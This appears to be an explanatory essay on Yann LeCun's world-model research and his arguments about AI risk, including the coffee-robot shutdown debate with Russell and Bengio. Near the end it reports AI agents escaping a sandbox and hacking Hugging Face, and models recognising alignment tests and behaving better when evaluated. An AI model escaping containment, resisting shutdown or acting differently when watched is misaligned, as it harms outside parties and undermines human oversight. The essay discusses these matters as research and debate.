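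He now favours a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor uses the representation of the visible part to predict that of the missing part. The encoder can leave out whatever can't be predicted. In the example with two futures, an encoder that keeps only y² turns both +1 and −1 into 1, which removes the uncertainty.

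In the same example, an encoder that turns everything into 0 makes prediction perfect but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. Losing the sign may also matter, because a driver needs to know whether the car ahead will turn left or right, even if that can't be predicted. LeCun wants representations to keep as much information as possible while remaining predictable, and much depends on how well training balances these two goals.

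His group at Meta, as Facebook renamed itself, applied the method to video in V-JEPA. Training hides parts of a clip and minimises

‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part, y the whole clip, E the encoder and P the predictor. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes slowly, which helps prevent collapse. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden parts only. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reported that the first V-JEPA models beat earlier video methods at recognising actions and were especially good at fine details of motion.

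In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) trained a larger version on more than a million hours of internet video. It predicted people's next actions in kitchen videos 44 per cent better than the previous best system. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to learn the effect of each movement. Given a photograph of the goal, the program searches for movements whose predicted result has a representation close to the photograph's. It was trained without rewards and could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data.

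This system resembles the agent LeCun described in 2016. The encoder handles perception, the predictor serves as the world model, and the distance to the goal is the cost. But the tasks were modest, and people supplied images of intermediate goals. Representations are also harder to check than pixels. *OmniRAS* (2026), which tests video models on surgery, notes that V-JEPA's training error can fall without the representations improving. The newer V-JEPA 2.1 adds training targets for every small patch of video and for several depths of the encoder.

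### AMI Labs

LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, and founded AMI Labs to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the company's funding at $1.03 billion. It also reported that research from LeCun's circle in late May supported predicting representations, but found that current models were still brittle.

Results have improved since then. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) trained a JEPA to predict the next state and propose actions at the same time, so that planning starts from sensible candidates. Its success rate on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects was 89.7 per cent, up from 28.6 per cent for earlier JEPAs, and it planned 32 times faster. On tasks with many steps, the success rate rose from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent, so it still failed more than half the time. Another group that includes LeCun is working on the brittleness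 with a method that corrects a world model during planning, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026).

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compared JEPAs with language models on text. They trained a small JEPA by pairing different descriptions of the same scene, then checked whether it grouped things the way an image model does. For each item, they compared its ten nearest neighbours in the text model with those in the image model. The overlap was 18.4 per cent for the JEPA, which has 109 million weights, and 15.4 per cent for a language model with 72 billion. On the same collection of texts, a model trained to predict the next word needed 42 times as many training examples to match a JEPA.

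That is a large gain in efficiency, but even the winning model shared fewer than two in ten neighbours with the image model. Such agreement also doesn't measure whether a model can do any particular task, and the analysis excludes models that predict the results of actions, which matter most to LeCun's plan.

### His case against language models

LeCun advised the researchers at ECCV to stop working on large language models and on generative models in general. On 12 November 2026 he repeated at a robotics workshop that human-level AI can't rest on language models alone. 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026) has the transcript. He argued there that intelligence is the ability to solve problems one has not trained for, so a high score on a fixed test proves little. A 17-year-old learns to drive in hours, while companies with millions of hours of driving data have no car that can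 drive itself everywhere. Some driverless taxis carry passengers, which LeCun attributes to world models that engineers built in by hand.

He also compares quantities of data to argue that text is not enough. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion word fragments of around three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A child's two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about a byte per second. Over four years, or some 60 million waking seconds, that also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. (雷峰网 gives the time as 60,000 hours, but four years contain only about 35,000.)

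This argument uses the same arithmetic as the cake analogy and has the same weakness, because raw bytes don't measure useful information. Children born blind grow up to be intelligent, although they receive far less data through their other senses.

LeCun's objection about planning is that a pure language model produces each word fragment in one pass through its layers, without trying alternatives or predicting what would follow from them. The model can write out its reasoning first, or another network can choose among many attempts, but he regards these as clumsy substitutes for searching with a world model. He adds that developers can never train a model on every question, so it may fail on an unusual version of an easy one.

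LeCun concedes that systems which generate and select answers are "no longer pure LLMs". The leading models of 2026 all reason at length before they answer, and many work as agents that act, look at the result and try again. His criticism of pure language models can therefore be correct but have little bearing on the products companies sell. His remaining claim is about efficiency and about the physical world, where an agent can't always undo a mistake.

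### How well AI copes with the physical world

Video generators challenge LeCun's advice to stop predicting pixels. Models such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Genie produce sharp, convincing video, so the blur that LeCun's group could not overcome in 2015 is no longer an obstacle. The usual method is now diffusion, in which a network turns pure noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, rather than the adversarial training LeCun had backed. He can explain diffusion as a series of steps towards lower-energy, more plausible images, so his general account in terms of energy has held up better than adversarial training. Genie also responds to a user's actions, which makes it a world model by LeCun's own definition, even though it predicts pixels.

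LeCun replies that a world model should help a machine to act, and a realistic picture doesn't guarantee that. Assran and colleagues similarly complained in 2025 that researchers tended to judge video generators by how their videos looked, and that the robots that planned with them had achieved little. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes other computer scientists who are now also turning to world models because they find language models too limited. However, several of the best-known projects generate pictures and scenes, which LeCun advises against.

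The wooden towers of 2016 are still a useful test of language models. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that handles images and text, for thousands of steps on simulated towers. The model then judged 94 to 97 per cent of new simulated towers correctly, but only about 60 per cent of the real towers Lerer's group had photographed, compared with 66.7 per cent for PhysNet in 2016.

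## How near and how dangerous he thought human-level AI was

LeCun was sure that human-level AI would come, but he doubted it was near because he thought AI still had no good way to learn how the world works. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky (2014) asked him whether AI would reach the singularity predicted by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. LeCun replied that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time", but that researchers had a long history of underestimating how hard they would be to build.

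He compared researchers who find a new technique to drivers who think they are on a highway and that nothing can stop them before they arrive, but who are really in thick fog, in a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He listed the waves of AI that had gone from hype to backlash: perceptrons (the simple neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s), rule-based systems, neural nets, graphical models and support vector machines. He said deep learning might be next, though each wave had left useful tools behind.

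The list is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes neural nets, which fell out of favour and then came back as deep learning, with more data and faster chips. The brick wall they seemed to hit in the 1990s was at least partly due to slow hardware.

LeCun also blamed exaggeration for the backlashes. In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said his least favourite description of deep learning was that it "works just like the brain". He thought this gave the subject an aura of magic and led people to promise things they couldn't deliver. On Reddit in May 2014, according to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he said that anyone who claims to have solved general intelligence should have to state their error rate on ImageNet or on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. He applied this test to two start-ups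 inspired by the brain, Numenta and Vicarious, and called Vicarious "mostly hype".

In April 2017 LeCun said human-level machines were decades away, as Castellanos reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (2017). Even two decades from then would be 2037, so he could still be right.

### The S-curve

LeCun's main argument against the singularity was about the shape of growth. Progress in AI felt exponential, he told Piatetsky, but the first part of an S-shaped curve feels exponential too. He added that a singularity needs something even faster than exponential growth. If x is some measure of AI's ability and r and K are constants, simple versions of the three possibilities are

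exponential: dx/dt = r·x

S-curve: dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

singularity: dx/dt = r·x²

The third equation makes x infinite after a finite time. LeCun called the factor (1 − x/K) in the second equation "friction". It has little effect at first, but it slows growth to a stop as x approaches the ceiling K. He expected the friction to come from physical, economic or social limits, and complained that futurists assumed there would be none.

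An S-curve starts out like an exponential and falls below it by exactly the fraction x/K, where K is the ceiling. When x reaches 1 per cent of the ceiling, the gap is 1 per cent, too small for any real measurement of AI to detect. LeCun was therefore right that people on the early part of the curve can't tell whether it is an exponential or an S-curve. For the same reason, they can't tell how high the ceiling is or when the curve will bend. It could bend far above human ability, so a runaway growth of machine intelligence is possible even with a ceiling, provided that friction slows it late enough.

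The dispute now centres on whether AI can speed up its own development. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. An intelligence explosion requires this loop to keep gaining speed even if the supply of computing power stays the same. A November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR found that AI was already speeding up AI research, by much more than Davidson had expected. He took this as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate the research and moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

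### The pace of progress in 2026

The fog image has held up worst in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Only about a fifth were counterexamples. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

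The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he expected that people who understood the new ideas in them would find uses for some.

A second line of evidence comes from pre-training. OpenAI published the prediction error, or loss, of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

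This may be a single jump rather than a new trend. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. That fits SemiAnalysis's account of several OpenAI models built on the same pre-trained base. Loss also leaves out much of what makes a current model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan (2026) points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

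Measures of what finished models can do show faster progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four such measures and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models trained to reason before they answer.

In a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer broke one index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's had done the same in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, which might mean only that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If AI were already driving its own progress, one might expect repeated speed-ups.

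All this is compatible with an S-curve, which keeps getting steeper until it reaches half its ceiling, but there is no sign here that the bend LeCun expected is close.

Critics of the fast view argue that these measures leave out open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and those where a computer can check success. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society. LeCun mentioned a similar social friction in 2015.

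The rejected papers matter a good deal for the singularity. AI research involves a lot of programming, which is checkable, so progress in programming can speed up the loop Davidson describes. Choosing which ideas are worth testing is harder to check, and if AI stays weak at it, people will remain the bottleneck.

### "Very stupid"

LeCun's early statements were less dismissive of AI's dangers than his later reputation suggests. In 2014, a Reddit user asked him about Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" effort, which aimed to make advanced AI safe before anyone built it. He answered that machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence were still "very, very far" away, which left time to work out what to do. But he said people had to take the problem very seriously, as they had with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

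When another user asked about his hopes and fears, LeCun said he wanted rules to protect privacy and prevent misuse, and that society had to prepare for AI's profound impact. He expected AI to arrive gradually, which would give people time to think. He thought it would be no more or less disruptive than indoor plumbing, vaccines, the car or the internet.

By February 2016 he was more impatient, and in a Facebook post he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and at least a few decades away. He said it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. In a passage he marked as not really serious, he added that if somebody did build a malevolent general AI, others could build a specialised AI just to destroy it.

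Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered within days in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He agreed that the danger was probably decades away, but said that people worried about it had been saying so all along. Its distance was therefore no argument against them. He also said that their concern was machines that do harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and that nobody he knew was worried about malevolent machines.

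Muehlhauser quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of a leading AI textbook. Russell explained that if an objective includes only some of the things people care about, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program divides a river's water between a factory and a town, and its objective counts only the factory's output. The best plan by that measure gives the town no water, even though the program has no ill will towards anyone.

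LeCun returned to the subject in a July 2016 Quora answer, which City AM's *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* quotes at length. He did not call a catastrophe impossible, but said "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He thought people clever enough to build a superhuman machine would probably not be stupid enough to give it unlimited power.

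His other reason was that people misjudge intelligence because they have encountered it only in other people. He wrote that the will to dominate is human, that only some humans have it, and that machines would be violent or jealous only if somebody built them that way. He had told the BBC much the same about hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. This argument answers the danger shown in films well, but it doesn't address Muehlhauser's point, because the program in the river example needs no drives.

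LeCun now also made the argument about a second AI seriously. He wrote that with equal computing resources the second, specialised machine would win, just as a shark or a virus can kill a more intelligent human. The comparison shows that intelligence doesn't make anyone invulnerable. But his plan would work only if people noticed the first machine's behaviour in time and still controlled as much computing power as it did.

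### An instinct and a learned objective

In January 2017 LeCun proposed a way to keep the planning agent described in his talks under control. The agent's behaviour depends on what its predicted cost measures, and in his slides LeCun split that cost into two parts. One is a safeguard he called the "instinct", which stays fixed whatever the agent learns. The other is learned from human trainers and estimates what they value.

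The second part uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a person's goals from their behaviour. LeCun suggested doing it by adversarial training:

1. Human trainers act in a range of situations, and so does the agent.
2. The learned objective adjusts itself to tell the two apart, giving the trainers' actions a low cost and the agent's a high one.
3. The agent changes its behaviour to lower its cost, which makes it act more like the trainers.
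4. The steps repeat until the objective can no longer tell them apart.

LeCun said that "for once" he agreed with Russell, who also wanted machines to learn their objectives from people. But Russell wanted the machine to remain uncertain about what people value, so that it would leave alone anything whose value was unclear. The instinct LeCun proposed is fixed and certain, and its designers have to get it right in advance.

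Yoshua Bengio later worried that an AI system smarter than people might stop them from setting its objective. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objective, much like the judging network in adversarial training. Bengio replied that such judging networks tend to be biased, and that a generator goes wrong when trained against one that has stopped learning. A capable agent might likewise find actions that score highly on the learned objective but that people would hate.

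Part of LeCun's plan is now routine. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI trained another network to predict which answers people preferred, then used its predictions as rewards. But this network shapes the model during training, while LeCun's agent would use its objective every time it made a plan.

### Fetching the coffee

LeCun, Russell and Bengio debated the danger of AI in the comments under a Facebook post in September 2019. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has a button that disables a person who might switch it off first. He said the robot would always press the button, even without a survival instinct or hatred.

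Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and p is the probability that the person switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected value is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero.

LeCun replied that only a fool would leave out a safeguard. If pressing the button carries a penalty of c, the robot's expected reward for pressing it is 1 − c, so it leaves the person alone as long as c is greater than p. This works within the example. He added that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, that people could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour, and that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. He also thought that goals a machine adopts only as a means to other goals would be weaker than built-in ones. If they are just as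 strong, he asked, why don't orangutans, which are not social animals, try to dominate each other?

Russell's deeper objection was that designers can't list every harmful shortcut and put the right price on it. LeCun gave him an example by mistake. To show that people correct bad objectives, he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which was exactly the error LeCun said only very stupid people would make. (LeCun himself had once offered clicks on "Like" as a natural reward for a program that chooses news stories.)

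LeCun found the Facebook story unremarkable because people had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. He and Russell agreed that nobody can predict everything an objective will lead to, but disagreed about whether people will always be able to correct it in time. LeCun thought a machine would be easier to correct than a company or a government, because engineers can change its objective directly. Russell replied that fossil-fuel companies, which pursue profit as a fixed objective, had so far defeated attempts to restrain them.

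Bengio suspected that LeCun would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell wouldn't. Bengio thought it was not too early to start work. He also worried that a greedy or careless person might release a dangerous system without safeguards. LeCun said they would be "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous intelligent machine.

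### Escaped agents

Companies now sell AI agents that act on their own for hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about this and similar incidents. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

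LeCun may well be right about the cause, and his explanation doesn't require the agent to want to dominate. But Muehlhauser and Russell had warned about this kind of failure, in which an agent does what it was asked in a way nobody wanted. The incident also counts against LeCun's confidence in engineers. He had argued that disaster would take ridiculously bad design, and by his own account a leading laboratory had produced such a design.

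It has also become harder to find out how a model would behave when it matters. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) compared 19 tests of whether models behave well with 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

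In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It judged the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

The founders of deep learning no longer agree about the danger. Bengio warned in November that society isn't ready for what is coming (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026), and Hinton is deeply concerned too. LeCun told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction, and that company leaders who talk about it frighten the public for no good reason. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, was similarly skeptical, calling superintelligence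 a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026).

LeCun restated his position in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that present systems weren't intelligent enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, he said, they only repeat knowledge people have already gathered. METR also relied mainly on the limits of present models, but that reason weakens as models improve. LeCun answers that they will improve gradually, in many fields, so no all-powerful AI can appear overnight. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.
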